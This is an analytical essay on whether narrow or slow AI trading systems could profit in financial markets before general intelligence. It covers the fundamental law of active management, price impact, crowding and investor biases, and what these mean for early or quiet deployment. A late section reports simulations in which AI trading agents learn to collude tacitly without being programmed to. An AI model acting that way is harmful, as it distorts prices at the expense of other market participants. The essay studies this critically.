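# Whether a narrow or slow AI would earn its owners money in markets before general intelligence, and what that does to early deployment

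## The argument and its premises

Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that a system could make its owners rich without matching people at every task. One narrow skill, or a broad but slow set of skills, might be enough if the owners can use it to make money in a market. The first question is whether that would happen before anyone builds a general intelligence, meaning an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. If it would, the second question is how the income would affect how early, how openly and how carefully developers put a system to work.

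Suppose a private firm of ten people owns a program that forecasts share prices and can do nothing else. Its forecasts are wrong almost as often as they are right, but they are slightly better than those of other traders. The firm trades on them with $50 million of its owners' money and expects to earn $1 million a year, or two percentage points, more than investments of similar risk usually return. No customer has seen the program and the firm has published nothing about it, but the extra income pays for a few engineers, who can work on a better program.

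### Narrow, slow and general systems

The forecasting program is a narrow AI, meaning it does one kind of task well and cannot do most others. It differs from a general intelligence in breadth. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, uses a common definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An excellent price forecaster may score close to zero on that measure and still be worth a lot of money. Narrowness can even help, since a specialised method can exploit regularities in its one problem that a general-purpose method isn't designed to use.

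Trading firms seem to have reached the same view. Language models such as Anthropic's Mythos do far too many kinds of work to count as narrow. But according to Blockworks' *Trading toward AGI*, even Mythos falls short at turning years of financial data into a two-minute price prediction, so the firms hire their own engineers, build their own data centres and develop their own models for this.

A slow AI gives useful answers but takes at least as long as a person would to produce them. One example is a slow brain emulation, a software copy of a scanned human brain. James Miller, a guest in a 2008 blog debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, thought the first emulation might need ten seconds to do as much thinking as a person does in one. Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted the debate in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

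A slow machine could still be profitable. Hanson argued that an emulation has little direct value if, adjusted for speed, it costs more than any human wage, but that exclusive rights to one costing less than most wages would be worth trillions of dollars. Ten copies of Miller's machine could together do one analyst's daily reading, and they would be profitable if they cost less in total than the analyst. However, they could not finish any single judgement sooner, so they could make a trade that stays good for a month but not one that expires within minutes.

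A system may also be slow at one task and fast at another. In a 2011 debate with Hanson at the trading firm Jane Street, Yudkowsky said he would expect an early AI to do arithmetic immensely faster than people but perhaps do basic scientific research a bit slower. An audience member argued that even a fast program trying to make all the money in the world would have to learn the quirks of every exchange and work at the exchanges' pace.

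### Edge and efficiency

The ten-person firm's two extra percentage points are its trading edge, or alpha, which is the expected return above what the market pays for the risk taken. In a good year, a program that buys shares with borrowed money will beat one that buys the same shares with cash, but it has no edge, because anyone willing to bear the larger losses of a bad year can do the same.

Nobody can expect to beat an efficient market, because its prices already reflect the available information. Traders who learn something new buy or sell until the price adjusts. The firm's program therefore has to be better than the people and machines that now set prices, not just cleverer than an ordinary saver.

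Traders compete away the opportunities they can find with their current tools, but a program that reads data nobody had read, or extracts new information from old data, may find others. When the program buys an underpriced share, though, its buying pushes up the price and uses up the opportunity, so even a real edge can earn little money.

### Trading and selling

"Earning money in markets" has two senses that are easy to confuse. Owners can trade, using the system's output to buy and sell assets such as shares, bonds or currencies. The people on the other side of those trades need not trust the system or even know that it exists. Owners can also sell the system's labour or the things it makes, but then they have to win customers over. Hanson's 2008 scenario was about selling, and he thought that a firm with working emulations might still need months or years for regulatory approval and for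 buyers to reorganise their workplaces.

A seller's income can grow with every new customer, while a trader profits from mispriced assets and earns less as others correct the prices. The essay *How the AI labs make profit (maybe, eventually)* applies this to AI companies. When a second firm acquires the same trading advantage, the two bid against each other for the same mispriced assets, which leaves a smaller total profit to divide. On this reasoning, a forecasting model could be worth more to a developer that keeps it than to all the customers who might rent it.

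Developers can sell an AI's work without revealing its source, and some trading firms have to disclose something about their results. Carl Shulman, the other guest in Hanson and Yudkowsky's exchange, imagined developers whose emulations wrote music, games and books for sale on a website, with no mention of who or what had made them. A hedge fund also sells a service to the clients whose money it trades, and it has to show them some kind of record, unlike a firm that trades only its owners' money.

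### The five premises

Several writers supplied parts of the argument over the years, but none set out the whole. Hanson wrote in 2008 that developers would start selling as soon as their machines undercut human wages, even at the risk of leaks. Sotala suggested in 2012 that a mind immune to human biases would reason more reliably and might exploit ours. In Nautilus' *The Last Invention of Man*, the physicist Max Tegmark imagined a secret team that earns its first millions from narrow programs. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, named algorithmic trading as a use of AI that becomes profitable long before general intelligence. In a 2026 post quoted in gentic.news' *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret* (2026), Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School argued that the first lab with a superhuman AI would keep quiet and make its money in financial markets.

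Mollick starts from a machine that already outclasses people, and Tegmark from one that is about to. That makes the profit easier to believe in, and it also makes their versions a poor guide to the ten-person firm. Put together for a narrow or slow system, the argument has five premises:

1. A modest capability yields a profit in markets.
2. Freedom from human bias supplies an edge, even to a system no more intelligent than the people it trades against.
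3. The profit is large enough to matter for the development of AI.
4. Profit, or a private record of it, replaces public demonstration as a way to obtain capital.
5. Developers therefore deploy early, and some of them deploy quietly.

Premise 2 gives only one way the firm could earn the profit in premise 1. Its program might make money because it has better data or runs more calculations, rather than because it lacks a bias. The program might also lack a bias that costs other traders money, yet gain too little from this to cover the firm's data, computers and trading fees.

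Premise 3, that the profit matters, is a much stronger claim than premise 1, that there is a profit. A million dollars a year would matter a great deal to a team of four programmers but not to a company that trains the largest models. *How the AI labs make profit (maybe, eventually)* puts the whole industry's net trading revenue at roughly $200 billion a year, with as much as $50 billion at some firms. It also gives a rough guess that OpenAI or Anthropic could perhaps raise $250 billion to $500 billion in one more funding round. If these figures are roughly right, that single round would bring in more than all trading firms together take in a year. A newcomer that captured 1% of the industry's revenue would be a very successful trading firm, but that $2 billion, before costs, would be a minor source of funds for a leading AI developer. So premise 3 may well be true for a small lab but false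 for a large one.

The argument also requires that money can buy progress. In the 2008 exchange in Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson objected that wealth gives its owner no special advantage in finding ways to get more wealth, since everyone else with money can pay for research too. Shulman answered that a developer with sole knowledge of a cost-effective design would get a vastly higher return on each dollar of research. He was talking about emulations, which could do the research themselves. His answer does not apply to the ten-person firm, because its price forecaster can't do research and the firm has to hire engineers and rent computers at the prices everyone else pays.

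Premise 4 contains two claims. The first is that a developer can fund itself from its own profits instead of relying on investors, which requires large profits. The second is that a private trading record can persuade investors. This could be true even if premise 3 is false, because a long, well-audited record may impress people even when the sums are trivial. Hanson illustrated the investor's problem with an imaginary company, UberTool, which sells perhaps a few minor patents, keeps its main improvements to itself and expects to suddenly dominate most industries one day. He asked what would convince a venture capitalist that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding. A trading record is a partial answer at best, because it is good evidence that a firm can forecast prices but weak evidence that it can build anything broader.

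Premise 4 could also fail because capital is easy to get without any profit. Miller argued in Hanson and Yudkowsky that a firm can raise all the money it wants if investors expect it to earn a long-run profit, so a rival's present earnings give the rival no financial advantage. Shulman accepted this only where lenders could trust the courts to enforce repayment and the firm could approach them without the government seizing its technology. As a private alternative, he suggested that developers could anonymously contact a few dozen billionaires and chief executives and prove their success by producing complex original text on a subject immediately after a request. Any chatbot would now pass that test, so it would no longer prove such a success.

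Recent experience has been closer to Miller's picture. Fortune's *As AI bubble warnings mount, a 23-year-old's $1.5 billion hedge fund* (2025) describes belief in coming general intelligence as a form of capital that has drawn billions into chips, data centres and funds such as Leopold Aschenbrenner's. According to *How the AI labs make profit (maybe, eventually)*, OpenAI and Anthropic reached valuations of around $900 billion while still spending more cash than they took in. Such companies have had little need of a secret trading desk to pay their bills. According to the same essay, investors' patience will probably last for about one more round of funding. If that is right, premise 4 will matter more afterwards than it has so far.

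Premise 5 combines two kinds of conduct that need different support. Early deployment needs little beyond premise 1, because owners have a reason to run a system that brings in more than it costs, however the income affects their funding. At that stage, the decision may look like ordinary business. Yudkowsky, who used "foom" to mean an AI rapidly improving itself, remarked in Hanson and Yudkowsky that "Any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity."

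Quiet deployment requires two further conditions. The owners must lose something by being open, as a trader does when rivals copy a forecast, and they must be able to raise money without publicity (premise 4). The ten-person firm meets both conditions easily. A company that makes its money by selling access to its models does not, although it can still use a system internally without releasing it to the public, which is called internal deployment.

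The word "therefore" in premise 5 needs its own evidence, because a developer may release a system early for reasons unrelated to trading profits, such as learning from its users or getting ahead of a competitor. Trading firms kept their methods secret from competitors long before they had valuable AI, so another secretive firm with a good model adds little support. Stronger evidence would be an AI developer that held a model back, or put it to use sooner than planned, because trading with it was more profitable than making it public.

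## How a small or slow forecasting edge becomes profit, and what limits it

A program that is right only slightly more often than it is wrong can earn a steady profit if it makes enough separate bets. In 1989 the finance researcher Richard Grinold expressed this in a formula that he named the fundamental law of active management. Active management means picking investments in the hope of beating a benchmark, such as an index of the whole share market. Menchero (2017), in *Rethinking the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, gives the original version:

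information ratio = information coefficient × √breadth

The information coefficient is the correlation between a trader's forecasts and the actual outcomes, with 0 for guesswork and 1 for perfect foresight. Breadth is the number of independent bets in a year. The information ratio is the yearly return above the benchmark divided by the volatility of that excess return, so it measures how dependable a profit is rather than how large. If the ten-person firm beats its benchmark by two percentage points in an average year, and that excess typically varies by four points either way, its ratio is 0.5.

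### Accuracy and the number of bets

Suppose every bet wins or loses the same amount and the program is right 51% of the time. Its information coefficient is 0.51 minus 0.49, or 0.02. On a single $1 bet, the firm expects to win two cents but will win or lose a dollar, so the result is almost entirely luck. Over 2,500 such bets, the expected winnings grow to $50. The typical deviation from that figure is also about $50, because good and bad luck partly cancel and the deviation grows only with the square root of the number of bets. The ratio of expected winnings to typical deviation for a year of 2,500 bets is therefore 0.02 × 50, or 1.

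A slow system that makes 100 bets a year benefits much less from averaging. Because the square root of 100 is 10, it needs a coefficient of 0.1 to reach the same ratio, five times what a system making 2,500 bets a year needs. A coefficient of 0.1 means being right 55% of the time.

Casinos profit from the same arithmetic. Kahn (2018), in *The Future of Investment Management*, compares a single $2.5 million bet at American roulette with 100,000 bets of $25. The casino expects to keep about 5% of the money either way. With the single bet, it has a 47.4% chance of losing $2.5 million, and its information ratio is 0.05. With 100,000 bets, the ratio is 16, and the casino will very probably keep between 4.5% and 5.9%.

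No investment manager comes near 16. Kahn estimates that only about one manager in ten reaches a ratio of 1 before expenses, and that such a manager beats the benchmark in 84% of years. *Dispersion and Alpha Conversion* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2020) found an average of −0.20 among nearly 1,900 US share funds over the three years to March 2020. So on paper, a program that is right 51% of the time and always has enough bets performs as well as the best professionals. The slow system has a harder task, because Kahn rates a coefficient of 0.05 as good and 0.1 as great. He sets the hit rate required for a coefficient of 0.1 a little lower, at 53%, because he assumes that forecasts vary in strength, which lets the trader bet more on the strong ones.

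An AI's accuracy at predicting whether prices will rise or fall is a poor guide to its profit unless the size of its wins and losses is also known. The mathematician Elwyn Berlekamp, an early contributor to the hedge fund firm Renaissance Technologies, said that a firm that trades a lot needs to be right only 51% of the time. Mauboussin and Callahan explain that this also depended on wins being slightly larger than losses. If the average loss is a tenth larger than the average win, a program has to be right 52.4% of the time just to break even, and at 51% it loses money. A manager who makes 50 bets a year and is right on only 30% of them can still reach a ratio of 0.3 if the average win is 2.6 times the average loss.

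### Independence, constraints and trading costs

The calculation assumes the 2,500 bets are independent, but in practice they rarely are. If the firm makes ten bets on each of 250 trading days, and all ten bets on a given day depend on whether technology shares rise, it effectively has only 250 independent bets a year, and its ratio falls from 1 to about 0.3. Menchero complains that many practitioners count every share they hold as a separate bet and so expect ratios that are too high.

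Shared risks can even cap the ratio. Menchero describes a model by Ding and Martin in which the information coefficient varies from one period to the next, because the same forces move many shares at once. As the number of shares grows, the ratio for each period approaches the coefficient's average divided by its volatility. If the coefficient averages 0.02 and has a volatility of 0.04, a firm that follows 100 shares gets a ratio of about 0.19. Following 10,000 shares raises this to 0.49, but adding more shares can't raise it above 0.5.

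Grinold's formula also assumes that the firm can hold exactly the portfolio its forecasts imply. Many funds are not allowed to bet on falling prices, for example. Later researchers multiplied the result by a transfer coefficient, the correlation between the returns of the ideal portfolio and the real one. According to Kahn, this coefficient can exceed 0.9 for a fund that trades futures in both directions and fall well below 0.5 for a fund with many restrictions. In his example, a stock picker with an information coefficient of 0.05, 2,000 bets a year and a transfer coefficient of 0.35 has an information ratio of 0.78, while someone who forecasts the whole market once a quarter, with twice the skill and fewer restrictions, has a ratio of only 0.12.

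The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, still teaches the law in its 2026 curriculum, but warns that forecasting the return and risk used in it requires judgement. The law also gives the ratio before trading costs, which can be larger than a small edge. By Kahn's rule, the expected gain on a typical forecast is the information coefficient times the asset's volatility. For a share that typically moves 2% in a day, a one-day forecast with a coefficient of 0.02 is worth 0.04% of the money invested. If buying and selling the share costs 0.03%, the gain falls by three-quarters and the ratio drops from 1 to 0.25. If it costs 0.05%, the firm loses money even though its program can forecast prices.

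Trading costs take less of the profit when trading is slower. Over a month, the same share typically moves about 9%, so a monthly forecast with a coefficient of 0.1 is worth 0.9%, and a trading cost of 0.03% takes only a thirtieth of that. However, the slow system needs more skill for each forecast.

### How long a forecast stays useful

A forecast loses value as the news behind it gets old and other traders act on it. Kahn imagines a firm that follows 300 stocks and receives new information on 12 of them each week, which gives it 624 independent bets a year (12 × 52). A machine that recalculated all 300 forecasts every second would still have only 624, because recalculating adds no new information. Faster calculation adds bets only if news also arrives faster or the machine detects news that slower traders miss.

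In this example about 4% of the old information goes out of date each week, so a system that takes a whole trading day to reach its answer loses less than 1% of the forecast's value. If a signal loses half its value every minute, only a thousandth of it is left after ten minutes. The loss from delay depends on how long the system takes compared with how long the signal lasts.

A firm can also make more than 100 bets a year with a slow system by running more copies of it. If one copy can judge 100 situations a year, 25 copies can judge 2,500, and being right 51% of the time is again enough. But the firm has to pay for the extra copies, and they all share one design. If they misread the same kind of news in the same way, their bets are no longer independent.

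Running more copies of a slow model doesn't help in markets where the profit goes to whoever reacts within a few milliseconds. In a discussion of Kosoy's argument about algorithmic trading, one writer objected that high-frequency traders were unlikely to use heavy machine learning soon because their limits on delay are so strict. The reply was that a learning system could run slowly in the background, setting the parameters of the fast trading programs and eventually designing them from scratch. Without placing any orders itself, the slow model might study the day's trades overnight and write a simpler rule for a fast program to apply thousands of times the next day. In terms of Grinold's law, the model would supply the skill, and the fast program's many trades would supply the breadth.

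This opens high-frequency trading to slow systems, but the fast program can exploit only the patterns its designer foresaw, and it keeps following a rule that has stopped working until the slow model detects the failure. The owners also need fast connections and good execution software, which established trading firms already have. A newcomer whose only advantage is a clever but slow model would probably do better using it for forecasts that stay useful for days or weeks.

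### Why markets leave some edge, and how it shrinks

A trading program's edge can only come out of other people's returns, whether they traded because they needed cash or because they made a mistake. Kahn retells an argument by the economist William Sharpe that investors as a group own the whole market, so those who try to beat it must on average earn the market's return before costs and less after costs.

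In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz explained why competition cannot remove every such opportunity. Research costs money. If prices already reflected everything it could uncover, nobody could recover that cost, so people would stop doing research and prices would stop reflecting its findings.

Their model has a safe asset and a risky one. Anyone can pay a fixed cost to learn part of the risky asset's future return, while everyone else tries to infer it from the price. The price is an imperfect guide because the asset's supply also varies at random, so a high price may reflect good news or a shortage. As more traders pay for the information, the reward for having it falls, because prices reveal more of it to those who haven't paid and each informed trader has fewer uninformed people to trade with. Traders stop buying the information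 once it leaves them no better off than the uninformed, at which point the profit from the remaining mispricing just covers the cost of the research.

In this model, cheaper information makes prices more accurate, so if AI lowers the cost of good forecasts for everyone, it should reduce what forecasts can earn. But while a firm's rivals still pay human analysts, the remaining mispricing has to cover those analysts' wages, and a firm whose program does the same work for a tenth of the cost can keep the difference. This supports the idea of an early profit, but only until rivals have similar programs.

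*Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) gives some idea of how fast an edge shrinks once others know about it. For each of 97 characteristics of companies and shares that academic studies had found to predict returns, McLean and Pontiff formed a portfolio that bought the fifth of shares with the best predicted returns and bet against the fifth with the worst. The average portfolio returned 0.58% a month during the original study's period, 0.40% from then until publication, and 0.26% after publication. Comparing each predictor with its own return in the original period, they estimated declines of 26% before publication and 58% after it.

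The 26% is an upper estimate of how much of the return was never real. According to Kahn, among 20 worthless strategies there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass the usual statistical test. A machine that can try thousands of strategies overnight will find many more false patterns. The remaining 32 percentage points are McLean and Pontiff's minimum estimate of the return that investors competed away after reading about the pattern.

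In data covering an average of 13 years after publication, the typical predictor still kept about two-fifths of its original return. More of the return survived in shares that are hard to trade or unusually risky, as one would expect if the cost of exploiting a pattern keeps traders from eliminating it. Predictors that used only past prices and trading volumes declined more than others, which is discouraging for a program that learns from price data alone. The decline after publication also gives any firm with a new method a strong reason to keep it secret.

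### Market impact and capacity

Secrecy cannot protect a firm from market impact, the price movement that its own orders cause. Large investors split each order into many small ones and spread them over hours or days to reduce this impact, but the price still moves.

The size of the movement follows a surprisingly regular pattern. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024), a survey of the Tokyo Stock Exchange, gives the rule as

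price impact = constant × daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily trading volume)

with a constant of roughly 1. An order four times as large moves the price only twice as far. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) describes the rule as one of the most robust regularities that researchers have found in markets in 30 years.

Suppose a share has a daily volatility of 2% and trades $100 million a day. The firm's forecast is worth 0.5% before impact, compared with 0.04% in the earlier example. If the firm pays the full impact on every dollar it invests, its profit varies with order size as follows.

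| Order as share of daily volume | Price impact | Edge left | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.10% | 0.40% | $1,000 |
| 1% | 0.20% | 0.30% | $3,000 |
| 2.8% | 0.33% | 0.17% | about $4,600 |
| 4% | 0.40% | 0.10% | $4,000 |
| 6.25% | 0.50% | 0 | 0 |
| 9% | 0.60% | −0.10% | −$9,000 |

Profit peaks when the order is about 2.8% of the day's volume, where price impact offsets two-thirds of the edge. At 6.25%, it offsets the whole edge, even though the forecast is as good as before. A strategy's capacity is the amount of money it can manage before this happens.

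Charging the full impact once is a simplification. The first shares in an order cost less than the last, and if the price follows the square-root pattern throughout, the average impact on a purchase is two-thirds of the final impact. But the firm also has to sell, and if selling has the same impact as buying, the most profitable order falls to about 1.6% of daily volume and the profit disappears for an order of 3.5%.

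The constant matters even more. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) tests the rule on Apple shares over 178 trading days and finds that the square-root form fits clearly better than a straight line. It estimates the constant at 0.69, or 0.34 after a correction for bias. The most profitable order in the table's example would then be 5.8% of daily volume with the first estimate and 24% with the second, instead of 2.8%. The study had to reconstruct large orders from anonymous trades, so its estimates may be off. The example therefore gives only a rough size for the limit.

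Researchers also disagree about why the rule holds. *Diffusive in plain sight* (2026) derives it from the requirement that price changes stay unpredictable. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026) criticises a different derivation, which treats the average impact of an order as if it were as large as the random variation in prices. *The "double" square-root law* presents evidence that the cause is mechanical. It finds that even the small pieces of a large order follow a square-root rule, and that their effect then fades. If impact is mechanical, a more intelligent trader can't avoid it by having better reasons to trade and can only time and split its orders better.

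Price impact limits a small edge far more than a large one. Under the square-root rule, the maximum profit on a trade grows with the cube of the edge, because a better forecast earns more on each dollar and also allows a larger order. Doubling the edge therefore multiplies the maximum profit by eight. If competitors reduce an edge by 58%, as happened to the average predictor in McLean and Pontiff's study, the maximum profit falls by about 93%.

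This may not matter much to the ten-person firm. At a profit of $4,600 a trade, it needs about 220 good trades a year to earn its $1 million. A developer seeking $1 billion from the same kind of opportunity would need nearly 900 such trades every working day. It could make fewer, larger trades in shares with more trading volume, but McLean and Pontiff found that less of the edge survives in those shares.

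The computer engineer Wei Dai described running into this limit. He took up active trading in February 2020 with no previous experience, and by his own rough estimate his portfolio grew about ninefold in six years. He said people underestimate how much harder it becomes to outperform as a portfolio grows. He could no longer buy or sell enough shares or options in smaller companies without moving their prices. He also accepted that luck was hard to rule out, and one unaudited portfolio proves little about skill. But his account of the limit fits the arithmetic, as does Renaissance's decision to cap the size of its Medallion fund.

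Capacity also explains why investors can fail to profit from a skilled manager. *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) models investors who send money to managers whose results suggest skill. As a fund grows, its costs rise faster than its size, partly because of market impact. Money keeps coming in until investors expect no more from the fund, after costs and fees, than from a benchmark with the same risk.

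Suppose a manager can earn 4% above the benchmark before costs, and that costs take one percentage point for each $100 million under active management. Profit above the benchmark is highest at $200 million, where costs are 2% and the manager adds $4 million a year. With a 2% fee, the whole $4 million goes to the manager and clients get exactly the benchmark return. If the firm instead trades $200 million of its own money, it keeps the $4 million as trading profit. Adding another $200 million would reduce that profit to zero.

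An AI trading fund that no longer beats the market may therefore have a skilled forecaster and too much money, so ordinary returns to clients are weak evidence that its forecasts are bad. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that Berk and Green's model accounts incorrectly for funds that are not at their best size, and proposes an alternative. But studies of market impact independently support the general point that a larger fund pays more to trade.

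### Many firms with similar models

Good models spread, and firms that train similar systems on similar data tend to want the same shares at the same time. The price then responds to their combined orders. Suppose five firms have the forecast from the table and each places the order it believes is ideal, 2.8% of daily volume. Together they buy almost 14%, the price moves by about 0.75%, and all five lose money on a correct forecast.

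Experienced firms would expect others to make the same trade, so they would trade less. If each places the order that is best for itself given the others' orders, the five together buy about 5.2% of the day's volume and share a profit of roughly $2,300. If they limited their combined orders to 2.8%, they would share $4,600, but each would then be tempted to buy a little more than its share.

McLean and Pontiff found signs of crowding in real markets. After a predictor was published, the returns of the portfolio based on it moved more closely with those of portfolios based on other published predictors, and trading volume in its shares rose. For a firm that combines many such signals, bets that were independent become correlated, which lowers the firm's information ratio even if each signal still works.

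Learning programs might make crowding worse, because they also interfere with one another's training. Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, simulated a market based on data for ten US shares and compared AI traders with an ideal trader who understood the market perfectly. The AI traders learned by trial and error which public signals predicted returns and how far their own orders moved the price. They learned the right general behaviour, such as buying more when the signals improved and committing a smaller share of their money when they had more of it. But each one's experimental trades added noise to the prices the others were learning from. As more AI traders joined, they responded too aggressively to the competition and fell further behind the ideal trader.

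A common way to test a trading model is to run it alone on historical prices, which don't react to its orders and contain no other copies of it. Gufler and colleagues warn that such tests can overstate profits. The AI traders in their study struggled, and they left more predictable patterns in prices than ideal traders would have. A firm with a better method could profit from those patterns.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) reached a very different result in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. In their simulations, a few AI traders that know an asset's true value repeatedly decide how much to buy or sell. They cannot communicate, and nobody has programmed them to cooperate, but they learn to trade less than they would under competition, like the five firms that hold back, and they keep profits above the competitive level.

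This can happen in two ways. The first occurs when prices are fairly inefficient and there is little random trading. A large unexpected price movement suggests that someone has traded too much, and the programs learn to respond by all trading aggressively for a while. This reduces everyone's profit, which deters each program from trading too much in the first place.

In other conditions the programs trade cautiously because they have learned badly, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". Suppose a program tries a large order and random trading by others happens to turn it into a loss. The program then assigns large orders a low value and rarely tries them again, so it never learns that the loss was bad luck. If the order instead happens to make a large gain, the program repeats it until it learns the order's true value. Only bad luck has a lasting effect, so all the programs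 become too cautious, which is profitable as long as none of them learns better than the others.

The traders in Dou and colleagues' study already have valuable private information and only have to decide how aggressively to trade on it. Those in Gufler and colleagues' study have to discover what predicts returns, and the experiment deliberately prevents collusion by giving them no information about past trades. Learning programs may therefore earn less while they are still looking for an edge and later compete less fiercely over one they have found.

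Crowding seems more likely than collusion in large markets. Dou and colleagues call their work a proof of concept, and in their model collusion weakens as the number of informed traders grows. In a real market, unusually high profits would attract more traders, as Grossman and Stiglitz's argument implies. The evidence for collusion outside simulations is also thin. Dou and colleagues cite a remark Gary Gensler made as chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission about signs that high-frequency trading machines had begun to cooperate without human involvement, but the remark doesn't include a measurement of profits.

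If a few established firms held back in this way, they would leave prices less accurate than they could be, and the ten-person firm could profit from correcting them. It would do best with small orders, because large ones would move the price against it, and a large price movement might set off the other programs' aggressive trading.

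## What freedom from human bias is worth to a trader

Premise 2, that freedom from human bias gives a trader an edge, assumes that human traders make predictable mistakes. Sotala noted that faulty reasoning leads people to make bad investments and even fall for scams. He suggested that a mind without such biases could gain both by reasoning more reliably and by exploiting the biases of others.

Traders who stop making a mistake keep money they used to lose, which at best brings their return up to the market's. To beat the market, they have to profit from mistakes that other people still make.

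Sotala traced some biases to mental shortcuts. For example, people asked how much a company will grow in five years tend to answer the easier question of how fast it has grown so far. Other biases may have social causes, since people who overrate their own prospects find it easier to win allies. A machine needs neither the shortcuts nor the inflated view of its prospects. But Sotala also cited evidence that more intelligent people are less prone to overconfidence and to hindsight bias, the feeling of having known the outcome all along. This suggests that some biases result from limited mental capacity, which would weaken premise 2, because a system no more intelligent than its rivals could have the same limits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of ten advantages of digital minds, which appears in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, includes speed,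 memory and easy copying but not freedom from bias.

### What biased trading costs

Investors tend to sell shares too early when they have risen and keep them too long when they have fallen, a habit known as the disposition effect. Odean (1998), in *Are Investors Reluctant to Realize Their Losses?*, measured it in customer accounts at a discount broker from 1987 to 1993. To compare how readily customers sold their winners and their losers, he used trading records to reconstruct each account's holdings day by day. He counted a share as a gain if it traded all day above the price the customer had paid, and as a loss if it traded all day below it.

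The customers sold winners at a much higher rate than losers, except in December, when many sold losers to reduce their tax bills. Odean found that they did not seem to be rebalancing their portfolios or avoiding the higher cost of trading low-priced shares. They may have expected the losers to recover, but later returns did not justify that hope. The habit lowered their returns, especially in taxable accounts, where selling a winner creates a tax bill and selling a loser can reduce one.

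Trading too often also lowers returns. In *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, Barber and Odean (2000) studied 66,465 households with accounts at a large discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The market returned 17.9% a year, the average household earned 16.4%, and the households that traded most earned 11.4%. At those rates, $10,000 grows over six years to about $26,900 in the market, $24,900 for the average household and $19,100 for the households that traded most. Barber and Odean think overconfidence can explain the heavy trading.

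The two errors may be connected. Gödker, Odean and Smeets (2026) suspected that investors judge their ability by the gains and losses they have realised rather than by their whole portfolio. Someone who sells winners and keeps losers would then see a string of successes. People who sold more often at a gain were overconfident about their ability, both among customers of a Dutch bank and in experiments. In the experiments, they also took more risk.

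If the busiest households had bought the whole market, they would have earned 6.5 percentage points more a year. But no rival could have collected all of that money, because part of what an overtrader loses goes to brokers. Similarly, any extra tax that Odean's investors paid went to the government. A program that only avoids both errors would earn the ten-person firm the market return on its $50 million, but none of the extra $1 million a year that the firm hopes for.

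### How a biased trade becomes someone else's profit

The firm can earn more than the market only if other people's errors move prices. Suppose many investors bought a share at $90 and it now trades at $100. Good news raises its value to $110, but the early buyers rush to lock in their gains, and their selling holds the price at $106. The program estimates the value at $110, regardless of what anyone paid for the share, and buys. Once the early buyers have finished selling, the price rises to $110, and the program has made the $4 a share that they gave up by selling too soon, a gain of 3.8% before costs.

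After bad news, the same bias delays the fall in price. If holders refuse to sell at a loss, the share stays overpriced for a while, and the program can bet against it until the price falls to the share's new value. This slow adjustment fits Odean's results, which suggest that the disposition effect may steady prices near levels where many shares have changed hands.

The profit depends on many people making the same error at once. If a thousand investors make unrelated mistakes, their trades mostly cancel out and the price hardly moves. The mispricing also has to be larger than the cost of trading on it. Finally, the program has to predict people's errors, and being unbiased is not enough for that. Sotala thought that an artificial mind might start without an efficient model of human behaviour.

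Investors are also harder to model than the example suggests. Ben-David and Hirshleifer (2011), in *Are Investors Really Reluctant to Realize their Losses?*, found a V-shaped pattern: investors are more likely to sell when a gain or loss is large than when it is small. They found little sign that selling jumps at the point where a loss turns into a gain, as it would if people simply liked to sell at a profit. Investors who had bought recently were much more likely to sell big losers than small ones. A program that assumes people hold on to every losing share might therefore bet against a share after a steep fall, when recent buyers are selling it and the price is already too low.

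### When a mispricing grows before it closes

An unbiased trader can be right about a share's value and still lose most of its money. Suppose a firm puts up $10 million, borrows another $10 million and buys 250,000 shares at $80 that are worth $100. Investors who were already too pessimistic become more so, and the price drops to $50, which makes the firm's shares worth $12.5 million. The lender gets nervous and demands its money back, so the firm has to sell. After repaying the loan, it has $2.5 million left, a quarter of its capital. If the price reaches $100 a month later, the firm has missed a profit of $5 million.

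De Long, Shleifer and colleagues analysed this danger in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (1990). Noise traders are people who trade on mistaken beliefs. In the model, rational traders dislike risk and have to sell after a short time, so they must worry about what the noise traders will believe by then. Nobody can predict this, so the rational traders bet only cautiously against the mispricing, and it persists. The noise traders can earn higher average returns than the rational ones. If they are too optimistic, they hold more of the risky asset and earn a premium for bearing risk that their own changing moods created. Biased traders therefore won't necessarily go broke and leave, even though these returns don't come from an edge.

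Shleifer and Vishny argued in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997) that the professionals who bet against mispricing mostly use other people's money. When a mispricing grows, their funds show a loss. Clients who can't tell bad luck from bad judgement withdraw their money, and the funds have to sell just when the opportunity is best.

The ten-person firm has no clients to lose. If it had used only its own $10 million in the example, it could have waited for the price to recover and made $2.5 million. Trading without borrowed money makes it safer to exploit other people's errors, but it also halves the profit. The risk is greater for a slow system because its forecasts suit mispricings that last for days or weeks, which have more time to grow before they disappear.

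### A cheap and common advantage

Nobody needs AI to avoid these errors. An index fund holds the whole market and rarely trades, so it avoids overtrading and involves no decisions about whether to sell a winner. Someone who prefers to pick shares can leave a stop-loss order, which sells automatically if the price falls to a set level. Liaudinskas's *Rationality and Disposition Effect in Algorithmic Trading* cites evidence that such orders reduce the disposition effect and can even reverse it, but also a finding that currency traders use them for only about 20% of the positions they close. Simple remedies have therefore not ended human error, and an unbiased trader still has mistakes to exploit.

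But any firm that can write a simple trading rule can try to exploit the same errors. As more unbiased programs compete to buy the share at $106, it reaches $110 sooner and each program earns less. Freedom from bias is therefore worth most where few other traders have it. Even on the medium-sized Copenhagen stock exchange, algorithms already accounted for about half of all trading in 2016 and 2017.

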